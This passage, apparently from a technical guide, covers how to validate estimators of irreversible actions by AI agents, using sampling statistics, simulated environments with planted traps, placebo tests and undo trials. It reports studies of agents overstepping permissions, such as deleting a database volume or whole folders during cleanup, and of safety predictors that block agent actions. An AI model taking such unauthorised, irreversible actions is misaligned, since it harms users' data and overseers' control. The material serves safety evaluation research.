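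Nobody knows *R* or *p*(*x*) in advance, so Marchant and Rubinstein start from the classifier's scores and update their guesses after each batch of labels. In one test, they estimated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for a classifier that finds matching records. About one in a thousand of the 53,753 pairs was a match. Simple random sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the methods that favoured suspicious pairs. On a dataset with roughly equal classes, it did about as well as the other methods.

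Importance sampling requires every action that might be irreversible to have some chance of selection. If a validator excludes all commands that look read-only, it can't find any irreversible actions among them, and weighting can't correct for the omission. Very small chances are also a problem, because a missed irreversible action selected with a chance of one in 50,000 adds 50,000 to the estimated number of irreversible actions. The estimate then depends on whether that one action was selected.

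When the cases of interest are rare, using a model's scores to choose which ones to label can produce confidence intervals that miss the true value too often. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of fraudulent payments among 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. They compared several sampling methods, running each 1,000 times with about 3,560 labels per run. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true share in 92% of runs with uniform random sampling, but in only 63%, 65% and 82% of runs with three methods that used a model's scores to choose transactions.

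Wu and colleagues suspect that the intervals failed because fraud was rare and the model made confident mistakes. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the score-guided methods rarely selected them. A run that found none of the 39 would tend to produce an estimate that was too low and an interval that was too narrow. All three methods set aside half of each selection probability for uniform sampling, so every transaction could be selected, but this guarantees a correct answer only with enough labels. On the seven other datasets, where positive cases were more common, coverage was generally close to 95%.

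At a base rate of 0.8%, irreversible actions are more common than fraud in the fraud data, but the ones the estimator misses are about as rare as fraud. In the million-action example, one unflagged action in 1,000 is irreversible, compared with about one fraud in 640 transactions. A validator who uses scores to choose which unflagged actions to label should therefore also label a large uniform sample and check whether the two samples lead to similar results.

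### Prediction-powered inference

Predictions can also stand in for some of the missing labels. *Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, averages a model's predictions over all the actions and then corrects that average with a small labelled sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimate for a mean, such as the base rate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)$$

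The first term is the average prediction over *N* unlabelled actions. The second is the average error on *n* labelled ones, where *y* is 1 for an irreversible action and 0 for a reversible one. If the model predicts too many irreversible actions, the second term subtracts the excess.

Suppose reviewers label 10,000 of the million actions at random. They find 80 irreversible actions, 70 of them among the 200 flagged and 10 among the 9,800 unflagged. The labels alone give a base rate of 0.8%, plus or minus 0.17 percentage points. For PPI, the validator could treat each flag as a prediction of 1 and everything else as 0. The average prediction is 2%, and predictions exceed labels by an average of 1.2 points in the labelled sample, so the estimate is again 0.8%. But the margin of error is now 0.23 points, wider than with the labels alone, because the flags disagree with the labels in 140 cases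 and this makes the correction noisy.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by using the data to set the weight given to the predictions. In this example, the best weight is about 0.35, which is also the share of flagged actions that are irreversible, and it lowers the margin of error to 0.15 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that predictions, used well, reduce the number of labels needed by a share equal to *R*², the proportion of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain. Here *R*² is about 0.30, so PPI needs about 30% fewer labels.

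That saving applies to the base rate. For recall, the main unknown is the number of misses, and flags don't show which unflagged actions are misses because all unflagged actions get the same prediction. A second predictor, such as a language model that reads the full session afterwards, might help if it can pick out actions that the first estimator missed.

PPI works with poor predictions, but it does rely on how the validator obtained the labels and the predictor. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, list three conditions:

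- The labelled and unlabelled actions come from the same population, with the labelled ones chosen at random.
- Nobody trained the predictor on the labelled actions.
- The information that the predictor uses is available for every action.

Developers are most likely to break the condition about training, since they often tune an estimator on the only labelled actions they have. Its errors on those actions are then unusually small, so the interval is too narrow. Song and colleagues demonstrate this with data on house prices. They also show that every method they tested, including using labels alone, is biased if the chance of getting a label depends on the unknown answer.

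The common-population condition fails when a team labels actions in a staging environment and applies the result to production. Lee and colleagues show that PPI can then be biased, while the Rogan and Gladen correction can remain unbiased. The correction still works if the base rate is different in production, provided that the classifier's recall and false alarm rate are the same in both environments.

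### Labelling whole runs by repeated halving

All these methods treat actions one at a time. Xie and colleagues instead use the order of events within a run to reduce the number of labels needed. Their binary search relies on each run having at most one point after which the robot cannot return to where it started without outside help.

A person judges the state in the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half must contain the turning point, and so on. For a run of *T* states, this takes a number of questions proportional to log *T*, instead of one per state. In a maze task with 200,000 visited states, Xie and colleagues needed about 3,260 labels, or about eight per 500-step run. In a task with a simulated running robot, they needed about 8,750 labels instead of 3 million.

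A validator could save even more by starting with the last state of each session. If everything is still recoverable at the end, one answer labels the whole session as reversible. In 1,000 sessions of 20 actions each, with irreversible actions scattered at random at a rate of 0.8%, about 850 sessions would contain none and need one question each. The other 150 or so would need up to five more, for a total of up to about 1,750 questions to cover 20,000 actions. Each question is harder, though, because the reviewer has to consider the combined effect of everything the agent did.

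Some sessions don't fit the assumption because they contain more than one irreversible action. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger at step 5 and deletes a volume at step 15, every state after step 5 is already irreversible, so the search never finds the deletion. In the example of 1,000 sessions, the search would miss about 12 of the 160 irreversible actions this way, and more if irreversible actions tend to occur together. The reviewer can avoid this by running a separate search for each thing at risk, such as the volume and the customer list, but this requires more questions.

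Because of time limits, a turning point can come later than the action that caused it. When Railway's 48-hour hold on a deletion expires, the loss becomes permanent, though the agent may be doing something harmless at that moment. Outside help can also reverse a turning point, as when Railway recovered the PocketOS volume. The reviewer therefore has to judge every state against the same recovery boundary and at the same delay after the action.

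Labels from one run are also far from independent. Seventeen answers can label a run of 100,000 states, which is useful for training a classifier, but the run still contains only one turning point to test it on. A validator who counts the 100,000 labels as separate evidence will report a confidence interval that is much too narrow. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measured this effect in simulations with data from Japanese broadcasts. Intervals that treated related observations as independent contained the true value in only 21% to 54% of simulations, rather than the intended 95%. Intervals that accounted for the grouping mostly came close to 95%, but fell to 81% in one setting where only about 15 broadcasts from one of the compared periods had labels.

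The same problem arises when reviewers label many actions from a few agent sessions. A common approximation divides the number of labels by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of labelled actions per session and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same session. With 20 actions per session and a correlation of 0.1, 2,000 labels carry about as much information as 690 independent ones. If reading a new session takes little extra time, reviewers will learn more from one action in each of 2,000 sessions than from 20 actions in each of 100.

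## Testing in simulated environments

In a simulation, a tester can let an agent destroy the same database repeatedly without harming anyone. The tester can also include as many irreversible actions as needed, whereas a random sample of 1,000 real actions contains only about eight. Because the tester wrote the simulation's rules, a program can compute whether an action is reversible, so no reviewer has to judge it.

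The test has five steps:

1. Build environments with planted irreversible actions of several kinds.
2. Compute the label of every action from the environment's rules.
3. Split the material by *mechanism*, the reason an action is irreversible, so that the estimator's developers never see some of the mechanisms.
4. Freeze the estimator, including its threshold, its prompt and any registry it consults.
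5. Score it on the held-out mechanisms, reporting recall and the false alarm rate for each one.

### Planting and labelling irreversible actions

A deletion with no backup, a message that an outsider has read and a lost encryption key are each irreversible through a different mechanism. Each irreversible action planted in the simulation also needs a reversible twin, the same command run in a state where it can be undone. For example, deleting a file that has a backup is the twin of deleting one that has none. Without twins, an estimator can get a perfect score on deletions by recognising the word "delete".

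A small simulated world can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow for each action that leads from one state to another. If every action has one certain result, an action is reversible if and only if some chain of arrows leads back to the state where it was taken. A standard graph algorithm sorts the states into groups whose members can all reach one another. The irreversible actions are those whose arrows lead out of their group, so one pass over the graph labels every action as reversible or irreversible.

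If outcomes depend on chance, or if recovery has a deadline, the program computes the degree of reversibility instead. Let *V*ₖ(*x*) be the highest probability of getting from state *x* back to the original state *s* within *k* steps. It is always 1 for *s* itself, and *V*₀ is 0 for every other state. The remaining values follow one step at a time:

$$V_k(x)=\max_b \sum_{x'} P(x'\mid x,b)\,V_{k-1}(x'), \qquad \varphi_K(s,a)=\sum_{x'} P(x'\mid s,a)\,V_{K-1}(x')$$

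Here *P*(*x*′ | *x*, *b*) is the probability that action *b* leads from *x* to *x*′. For the volume whose restore works half the time, *V*₁ is 0.5 and *V*₂ is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, the figure given earlier for *K* = 3.

Computed labels are more reliable than judging by eye. In Sokoban, pushing a box against a wall often looks irreversible, but Grinsztajn and colleagues show a position in which the player can restore the starting position in 17 moves. If recovery must happen within ten moves, the same push is irreversible. The recovery boundary must also exclude elapsed time, because otherwise the simulator never returns to an earlier state and every action is labelled irreversible. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without environment resets, includes a "reset oracle" for such labels and an adjustable degree of reversibility.

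Simulations of office and software work are too large to map completely, so their builders usually compare states before and after a run. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built 69 families of tasks from the routine work of running software, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. A script resets the simulated system before every run. Afterwards, a fixed program checks the changes against lists of what the agent should have changed and what had to stay untouched. This identifies changes to the wrong objects but not whether they can be undone, so a tester who wanted reversibility labels would have to add a search for actions that restore the earlier state.

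Ji and colleagues wrote mocks, programs that imitate a service's commands and responses, for services too heavy to run in each test. A mock has only the recovery routes its author wrote into it, so labels from it can be wrong in the same way as proofs from an incomplete planning model.

### Why to split by mechanism

Suppose a tester builds a simulated company with four planted mechanisms and 100 irreversible actions for each. Each irreversible action occurs in its own episode (one complete run of a task). Estimator A learns from training data which commands led to losses. Estimator B lists what an action would destroy and checks whether a copy exists elsewhere, without learning from the data.

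The usual split puts 80% of the episodes in the training set and 20% in the test set. If the tester draws equally from each mechanism, the test set has 20 irreversible actions from each, or 80 in total. Estimator A flags 76 of them (95%) and Estimator B flags 49 (61%), so A looks much better.

To split by mechanism, the tester trains the estimator on three mechanisms, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until each mechanism has been held out.

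| Held-out mechanism | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deleting a file that has no backup | 10 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Replacing an encryption key without saving the old one | 2 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Shortening how long the company keeps its backups | 0 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Emailing a confidential file to an outsider | 4 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| All four | 16 of 400 (4%) | 244 of 400 (61%) |

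A's recall falls from 95% under the usual split, where the test episodes were new to it but the mechanisms were familiar, to 4% when the mechanisms are also new. B's average recall stays at 61%, but that average hides a complete failure on emails, because sending a file destroys nothing and B finds nothing to check.

A sensible rule is to treat two actions as sharing a mechanism when the same fact prevents recovery from both. For example, deleting a file and dropping a database table use different commands, but they share a mechanism if both are unrecoverable because there is no backup. Putting one in the training set and the other in the test set would give A a hint about the answer.

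Published results show a similar, though smaller, drop. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on runs from the SafetyDrift benchmark to predict whether an agent's run is heading for a hazard. On other runs from the same benchmark, the network caught 96.3% of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 10% to 29% of safe ones.

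The detection rates reported for SafetyDrift are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests a test set of only about 27 unsafe runs. Even with a sample that small, the 95% interval for 26 detections out of 27 is 81% to 99.9%, so sample size alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The other benchmarks differ in tasks and attacks as well as mechanisms, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the mechanism. A tester who builds the environments can measure that effect by keeping the tasks the same and changing only what blocks recovery.

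### The experiments of 2021

Grinsztajn and colleagues ran their experiments in 2021 with small networks in small games, not language-model agents with access to company systems. The experiments are still useful for learning to distinguish a test of an estimator from a test of the agent that uses it.

The test environments were three games: Cartpole, Turf and Sokoban. In Cartpole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. In Turf, an agent walks to a goal either along a stone path or across grass, and walking on the grass permanently spoils it.

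| Experiment | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, with a penalty for hard-to-reverse moves as the only reward | The agent reached the maximum score of 200 | Agent |
| Cartpole, with the estimator frozen after 300,000 steps | Estimated reversibility fell as the pole leaned further or swung faster | Estimator, judged by eye |
| Cartpole with a limit of 50,000 steps, where the estimator filtered random moves | "Seemingly infinite" scores, against best scores of 1,152 and 2,801 for two standard learning algorithms | Agent |
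| Turf, where the program rejected moves with an estimated reversibility below 0.2 | No spoiled grass during the whole of training, over 10 runs | Agent, and indirectly the estimator's recall |
| Sokoban, 1,000 levels, with a penalty for hard-to-reverse moves | The agent consistently solved all levels | Agent |
| Sokoban, with estimates compared to the truth | "High accuracy" | Estimator |

Only two of these results measure the estimator directly, and neither reports recall or false alarms. The Cartpole check compares a plot with physical intuition. Exact labels would be hard to define for Cartpole because the pole's angle varies continuously and almost never returns to exactly the same value. Sokoban has exact labels, but "high accuracy" is weak evidence when few moves are irreversible, because an estimator that never flagged anything would also be highly accurate.

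The Turf test comes closest to measuring recall. The program rejected moves before they happened, and an untrained agent tries many moves more or less at random. The grass stayed unspoiled, so the estimator caught every step onto grass that the agent attempted. The false alarm rate is unknown, but the program allowed enough safe moves for the agent to reach the goal.

In all three games, the estimator was tested on the same game it had learned from. The Sokoban levels differed, but irreversibility always came from a stuck box. At best, the training and test data were split by episode. Sorstkins and colleagues later criticised the method for using a single threshold that needs retuning in each new environment, and a fixed time window that misses returns by a long route. Retuning is also a problem for validation, because a threshold adjusted for each test environment isn't frozen.

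### Checking that a scenario is informative

A planted trap is useless if every agent falls into it or if none can. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test to screen out such traps. The paper studies coding agents that do more than the user asked, for example by deleting the only copy of a password file during a tidy-up. Its traps are rules that fire when an agent does something of that kind.

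Before admitting a scenario, they run three scripted agents through it, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. If *T* is the set of traps that an agent triggers, the scenario must satisfy

$$T_{\text{cautious}}\subseteq T_{\text{moderate}}\subseteq T_{\text{overeager}}, \qquad T_{\text{cautious}}\neq T_{\text{overeager}}$$

A less cautious agent must trigger every trap that a more cautious one does, and the overeager agent must trigger at least one that the cautious agent avoids. In one scenario, a user asks for a cleanup of an unfamiliar folder. The cautious script deletes only temporary files and triggers no traps. The moderate script also deletes an old database file from a folder named "legacy", which triggers one trap. The overeager script deletes that whole folder and another full of old scripts, which triggers two traps.

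Three further checks require that the scenario is well formed, that an agent can reach every trap, and that it can finish the task without triggering any. The last check matters a great deal for reversibility because if the only way to do the task is irreversible, an estimator can succeed by flagging the whole task without looking at individual actions.

Qu and colleagues admitted 500 of 505 candidate scenarios and rejected the other five as duplicates. The comparison of scripted agents therefore rejected nothing, so it's unclear how well it would catch a bad scenario. Real agents may also still not reach the traps in scenarios that pass. In one repetition of the benchmark, no agent triggered any trap in four of the 24 categories, which together hold 62 of the 500 scenarios. An estimator tested on those agents' actions would have had nothing to flag in those categories. A tester can give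 the estimator the overeager script's actions instead.

The traps mark actions outside the user's permission, and some of those are easy to undo. To validate a reversibility estimator, a tester would keep only the traps that are irreversible within the stated recovery boundary. The tester would also score a few crude rules on each scenario, such as flagging everything or flagging every command that contains "delete", because if a crude rule gets full marks, an estimator that has learned nothing better can too.

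The wording of the task can also reveal the answer. Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped with the paragraph, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. An estimator that reads the user's request could likewise match the action against the text without working out the action's consequences.

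Ji and colleagues' design would reveal whether an estimator's answers depend on how the instruction is worded. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task family, 2,208 in all, and kept the simulated system unchanged. The wording therefore doesn't affect whether a given action in a given state is reversible, so a yes-or-no estimator whose answer for the same action and state changes with the wording must be wrong at least once.

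### High accuracy with weak recall

The most thorough recent test of this general kind evaluated programs that predict danger, not irreversibility. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as predictors in two simulated environments. HarnessAudit covers digital office work with rules about permissions and information flow, and IS-Bench covers household tasks such as pouring water near electrical equipment.

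Each predictor received the history of a recorded run and the agent's next proposed action. It predicted whether a given step would break a safety rule and, if so, which one. The step could be the proposed action or a later one, up to the sixth step in HarnessAudit and the third in IS-Bench. The reference label came from the rest of the recording.

Models often had high accuracy but low recall, because most steps were harmless and the models got those right. The problem was worst in IS-Bench when the predictor had only general safety advice, or rules extracted from other tasks, instead of the current task's rules. Accuracy was also a poor guide to choosing a predictor. When Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B with the full rules, simulating each step in turn gave higher accuracy but lower recall than forecasting the sixth step directly.

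They also measured whether a predictor named the right rule. Among the steps that either the label or the predictor marked as risky, they counted those where both listed at least one of the same broken rules. Validation of a reversibility estimator can include a similar check if the estimator also outputs which mechanism blocks recovery. An estimator that flags a deletion because it classifies the file as confidential, when the real problem is a missing backup, will probably fail to flag the deletion of an ordinary file that also has no backup.

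Recall generally fell for steps further ahead. In HarnessAudit, Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall at every later step than at the first, whichever rules and forecasting method it used. The decline wasn't steady, and recall fell less for some models than for others. Part of the decline comes from the design of the task, since forecasting the sixth step also requires guessing what the agent will do before it.

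Long horizons matter for reversibility when an action causes a delayed loss. For example, if a company shortens how long it keeps backups, nothing is lost on the first day, but the old copies disappear when the new limit takes effect. Testers should include some delayed losses and report recall for them separately. Otherwise, good results on immediate deletions will hide failures to detect the delayed ones.

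### Why safer behaviour does not validate the estimator

One shortcut is to connect the estimator to an agent and see whether the agent behaves more safely. Zhao and colleagues also did this, then deliberately altered the predictions. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-27B in HarnessAudit, where the predictor could block actions. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the safety score measures how well the agent stayed within its permissions.

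| Prediction given to the agent | Verdict used for blocking | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | Original | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced by unrelated text | Original | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Verdict and explanation reversed | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a sandbox | From the observed result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The reversed predictor got the highest safety score, so ranking predictors by the agent's safety would select it. The reversed predictor blocked actions that the original rated harmless and allowed those that the original rated risky. Because most actions are harmless, the agent could do very little and so broke few rules. Feedback from running the action should be far more accurate, but it scored about five points lower.

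The row with unrelated text is weaker evidence than it looks because Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation but kept the original verdict, so the program still had the predictor's judgement about what to block. The effect also varied by model. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, removing, garbling or replacing the explanation lowered both safety and task completion, which suggests its content was of some use to that agent.

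Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and underrate a good predictor because the agent doesn't use it. When consulting the predictor was optional, GPT-5.6-Terra did so in 25% of its HarnessAudit runs and in none of its IS-Bench runs, so a lack of improvement in IS-Bench was no evidence against the predictor.

The results for POLAR, the system of declared inverse actions, have the same weakness. Kang and colleagues reported task reward, which they say does not directly measure prevented harm. They tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The largest gain was 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, for a small model on airline tasks, and the largest loss was 0.24, for a bigger model on retail tasks.

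A fall in reward may even result from a correct estimate. In the retail tasks, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, all of which customers can legitimately request. If an estimator correctly labels one of these actions irreversible and the system then blocks it, the agent fails the task.

A rise in reward is no better as evidence. On the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues also tried a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses. The airline had none, so this version blocked almost every change. It raised the reward of the model Qwen3-8B by 0.087, while the full system raised it by 0.080 in a separate run, with widely overlapping intervals. A weak agent that makes many wrong changes may do better simply because it makes fewer changes, so the full system's gain is no evidence that POLAR blocked the right ones.

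### The placebo test

A placebo test separates the effect of blocking the right actions from the effect of blocking in general. The tester runs the agent with the real estimator and records every score. In the placebo run, the program shuffles these scores among the proposed actions, so it blocks the same share of actions regardless of what they do. Everything else stays the same, including the message the agent gets after a block. If the agent is as safe with shuffled scores as with real ones, its safety is not evidence that the estimator works.

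The hypothetical estimator flagged 300 of 10,000 actions and caught 60 of the 80 irreversible ones. Shuffling its scores would still block 300 actions, but would catch only about 2.4 irreversible ones on average. This placebo is too easy to beat, though, because most of an agent's actions only read data, and an estimator can do well just by not flagging them.

A stricter version shuffles scores only among actions that change something. If there are 1,000 of these, including all the flagged and all the irreversible actions, the placebo blocks 30% of them and catches about 24 irreversible ones. The real estimator catches 60, and the difference of about 36 is what it adds beyond knowing which actions change something. Shuffling only among calls to the same tool is stricter still, and shows whether the estimator adds any information beyond the tool's name.

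Blocked agents often try something else, so the runs with real and shuffled scores soon contain different actions. The tester should match the share of proposals blocked, not the total number, and repeat the shuffle several times to see how much the results vary by chance. The test loses power as the blocking rate approaches 100%, because nearly the same actions are then blocked under real and shuffled scores.

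One of the 2021 results rules out random rejection as an explanation, even without a separate placebo test. In the long version of Cartpole, the estimator filtered moves that a program had chosen at random. Rejecting some of those moves at random would have left the remaining moves random, and the random runs in the training data lasted about 20 steps on average. The very long runs must therefore have come from the estimator's choice of which moves to reject. But this only shows that the estimator could usually tell which of two moves was better, which is much weaker evidence than a recall figure.

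### Circular tests

Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks on the rules that adjust a tool's class according to the details of the call, and all of them passed. Because the expected answers came from the same rules, Waghmare and Sufi present the result as showing that the program follows its rules, not that the rules are right.

Checks like these are worth running because they catch programming errors, but they can't catch a wrong rule. The registry classed a Git commit as restorable, and any check based on that entry would have passed. But a trial with real files showed that the documented undo fails during a pending merge.

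A tester can check whether a test is circular by putting a deliberate mistake into the estimator, such as a rule that anyone can undo a sent email. If the expected answers change along with the estimator and everything still passes, the test is circular. A simulation can also be circular in a subtler way when the same person writes both the estimator's list of inverse actions and the simulator's rules. If that person wrongly believes that cancelling a booking always restores the seat, both will contain the error and the test will miss it. Someone else should write the simulator, working from the real system's documentation and past failures.

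### From planted mechanisms to real ones

A good score on held-out mechanisms is evidence that an estimator can detect irreversible actions it was not built for. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of mechanisms tested, not the number of actions. An estimator that detects all 12 held-out mechanisms could still fail on up to 22% of the mechanisms in the population they came from, even if the tester ran each one 1,000 times.

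That calculation assumes that the 12 are a random sample of real-world mechanisms, which they never are, because testers plant what they have thought of or read about. Before the PocketOS deletion, a simulation would have revealed the danger only if its designer had thought to let API calls skip the dashboard's delay. Basing scenarios on documented incidents, as Ji and colleagues did, adds mechanisms that have already caused harm. Trials on copies of real software can reveal mechanisms that nobody planted.

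A simulation can't supply real frequencies either, because its designer chooses how often each kind of case occurs. In the tests that Ji and colleagues ran, agents acted on the wrong object or too broadly in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. A rate that high is useful for collecting examples, but it doesn't estimate how often agents make these mistakes in real work. Precision measured in such a test doesn't carry over to ordinary use, and probabilities learned from it need correcting before they are applied there.

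Even recall, when averaged over mechanisms, depends on how often each mechanism occurs. Estimator B detected 88%, 81% and 75% of three kinds of irreversible action and 0% of the fourth, emails to outsiders. Its overall recall was 61% because the tester planted equal numbers of each kind. At a company where emails make up 70% of irreversible actions and the other three kinds 10% each, its recall would be about 24%. If emails made up 10% and the others 30% each, it would be about 73%. A team can use the four separate recall figures from the simulation, provided each mechanism works the same way in its own systems, but it has to get the frequencies from its own logs.

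## Trying to undo actions in copies of real systems

In an *undo trial*, a tester carries out an action in a disposable copy of a real software system and then tries to restore the earlier state. A failed recovery damages only the copy, and the copy can contain obstacles to recovery that nobody thought to include in a simulation.

### Running an undo trial

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a company could recover from an agent deleting a column in its customer database. The trial has seven steps:

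1. Copy the database, the programs that use it and whatever backups the company really has.
2. Record the state within the recovery boundary, such as every table's structure and rows but not the log times.
3. Run the deletion with the agent's own command and account.
4. Let other work happen. For example, a second user adds some customers and edits others.
5. Attempt recovery within the time limit, using only the permissions and tools that the real actor would have.
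6. Check that the column is back and that the second user's work is still there.
7. If either check fails, start again from a fresh copy with a stronger recoverer, such as a database engineer, if the boundary allows one.

The recoverer must not see the record made in step 2, because that record is a complete backup, which the company may not have. The copy must also include more than files. *Checkpoints* are saved system states that can be restored later. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on fast checkpoints for agents, points out that rolling back only the files leaves running programs in a state that no longer matches them.

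Comparing states by eye is unreliable, since a screen can look the same after a hidden configuration file has changed. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, and tested recoveries by continuing the original task. The researchers replayed successful runs several times and kept those that succeeded every time. They then pushed the agent off course partway through, gave it a chance to return, and replayed the remaining actions. A recovery counted if the screen matched and the task still succeeded. This test can detect hidden damage only if the damage affects that task.

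Checking that restored files behave like the originals is also a weaker test than checking that their contents match. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that accidentally overwrote six deliberately malformed test files with valid ones while repairing an astronomy library. It later created new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents differed from those of the originals. A byte-by-byte comparison would detect the difference.

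If outcomes depend on chance, the tester also has to measure how much two runs differ when nothing has changed. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, edited the instructions of a simulated airline service agent and then restored the saved originals. Two runs of the unedited agent had the same outcome on 95% of test tasks. Runs from before the edit and after the restoration also agreed on 95%, so the remaining 5% does not show that the recovery was incomplete. When Wang and Qi hid the old instructions and had a program write an undo, agreement fell about 16 percentage points below the level for unedited runs.

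### Protecting later work

Step 4 matters because a recovery can restore the old state perfectly and still do damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. They tried each one in four situations with four versions of the file, for 48 observations in total.

| What happened | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has edited it since | Merge the versions |
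|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's work | Declined | Removed only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erased the colleague's work | Declined | Declined |
| The program could not save a copy first | Edit withheld | Edit withheld | Edit withheld |

The four versions differed only in their characters and line endings and always gave the same result, so the 48 observations amount to at most 12 distinct tests. These tests do not show how often restoring a whole file erases later work in real offices.

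Waghmare and Sufi made another 32 observations with six Git and SQLite tools (SQLite is a small database program), covering 16 scenarios with two sets of test text each. In one scenario, the agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the recoverer deleted the table. This restored the database's original state exactly but lost the other person's row. In another, a colleague made a Git commit after the agent's, and moving the branch back by one commit removed the colleague's commit instead of the agent's. A simple check that the branch tip or table had not changed since the agent's action prevented both losses, but it left the agent's change in place for someone to deal with.

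*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested the same problem on a larger scale, with agents that modify their own harness, the software around a language model that holds its prompts, tools and settings. In each of 300 tasks, one change to the harness was followed by a second, legitimate one. To succeed, the recoverer had to remove the first change, keep the second and alter nothing else.

| Recovery method | Second change in a different part of the harness | Second change in the same part |
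|---|---:|---:|
| Restore a snapshot of the whole harness | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values that the first change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run a recovery program written by a language model (EvoUndo) | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The full snapshot failed every time because it also removed the second change. It would have looked like the best method if the only test had been whether the harness matched its earlier state. The narrower snapshot preserved changes elsewhere but often failed when both changes affected the same part. For example, if both add an item to one list, restoring the saved list deletes both items. EvoUndo never succeeded where the narrower snapshot failed, so its extra complexity did not help in this test. It is intended for cases where nobody can save and restore the old values directly, which the test did not cover.

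A validator who uses these figures as labels has to state what kind of recovery is required, because all 300 first changes were reversible if the company could accept losing the second change.

### Why failed recoveries are weak evidence

Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing text drafts and tried to recover the drafts in two ways. Their experiments show how much the outcome can depend on the recovery method.

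| Draft | Open the address again | Reopen the closed tab |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, never saved | Not recovered | Recovered in Chromium and Firefox, but not Safari |
| Plain text, saved by the page after every edit | Recovered | Recovered |
| Plain text, with only the first edit saved | First edit only | Full draft in Chromium and Firefox; first edit only in Safari |
| Formatted text, never saved | Not recovered | Not recovered |

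A tester who only reopened the address would wrongly conclude that closing a tab in Chromium or Firefox permanently destroys unsaved plain text. Neither method restored the formatted text, so its label remains unresolved.

In the EvoUndo study by Sah and colleagues, a language model proposed changes to agent harnesses, each with its own recovery plan, and the plans failed for 197 useful changes. The researchers then wrote a program that builds recovery plans by fixed rules, with access to the state before the change. The program recovered 48 of the 197 with a basic set of recovery operations, and 191 with operations for restoring files, ordered lists and network connections. The other six failed because of flaws in the program's rules, such as confusing a tool's name with its identifier, so they may be recoverable too. If a tester had labelled all 197 irreversible after the first failure,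 at least 191 of the labels would have been wrong.

Agents often fail to recover because they don't try. Bang and colleagues found that telling agents to return to an earlier state raised their recovery rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points compared with letting them carry on. Better tools also help. Zhuang and colleagues resumed each of 50 stuck agent runs twice from the same state. Agents completed 8% of the tasks when they could only continue and 30% when they could return to a saved checkpoint.

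*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery from faults in 36 workflows, including payments, database changes and cloud administration. In the main test, a service carries out the agent's request but the confirmation never arrives. If the agent assumes a subscription payment failed and sends it again, the customer pays twice. Each trial runs the task once with the fault and once without it, using the same random seed. This separates agents that cannot recover from agents that could not do the task even without the fault.

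On 12 held-out workflows, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the 2,880 runs without a fault. On tasks they could complete, they recovered from the fault 46.7% of the time. Retrying without a check produced duplicate effects in 53.3% of trials.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the services caused most of these failures. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 attached an identifier to each request so that a service could recognise and ignore a repeat, but only three of the 12 workflows used services that supported this. Recovery rose from 33% to 97% when the researchers added support to all 12, with the same models and tasks. A label based on the 33% result would have treated a missing feature of the service as a property of the action.

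UndoBench also provides little evidence about whether actions can be undone. It counts a double charge as a failure even if a refund would correct it. Its main comparison left out restoring a saved copy, partly because nobody could take snapshots of remote cloud and payment services. It also left out compensating actions, because the agents had none prepared. A failed UndoBench run should therefore never be labeled "irreversible" without a separate recovery attempt.

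### Correcting a label

Undo trials are particularly useful for checking labels that people wrote from documentation. For example, Waghmare and Sufi's registry labels a Git commit as restorable, but its documented undo fails during a pending merge. That undo is a soft reset, which moves the branch back to the previous commit without changing the files.

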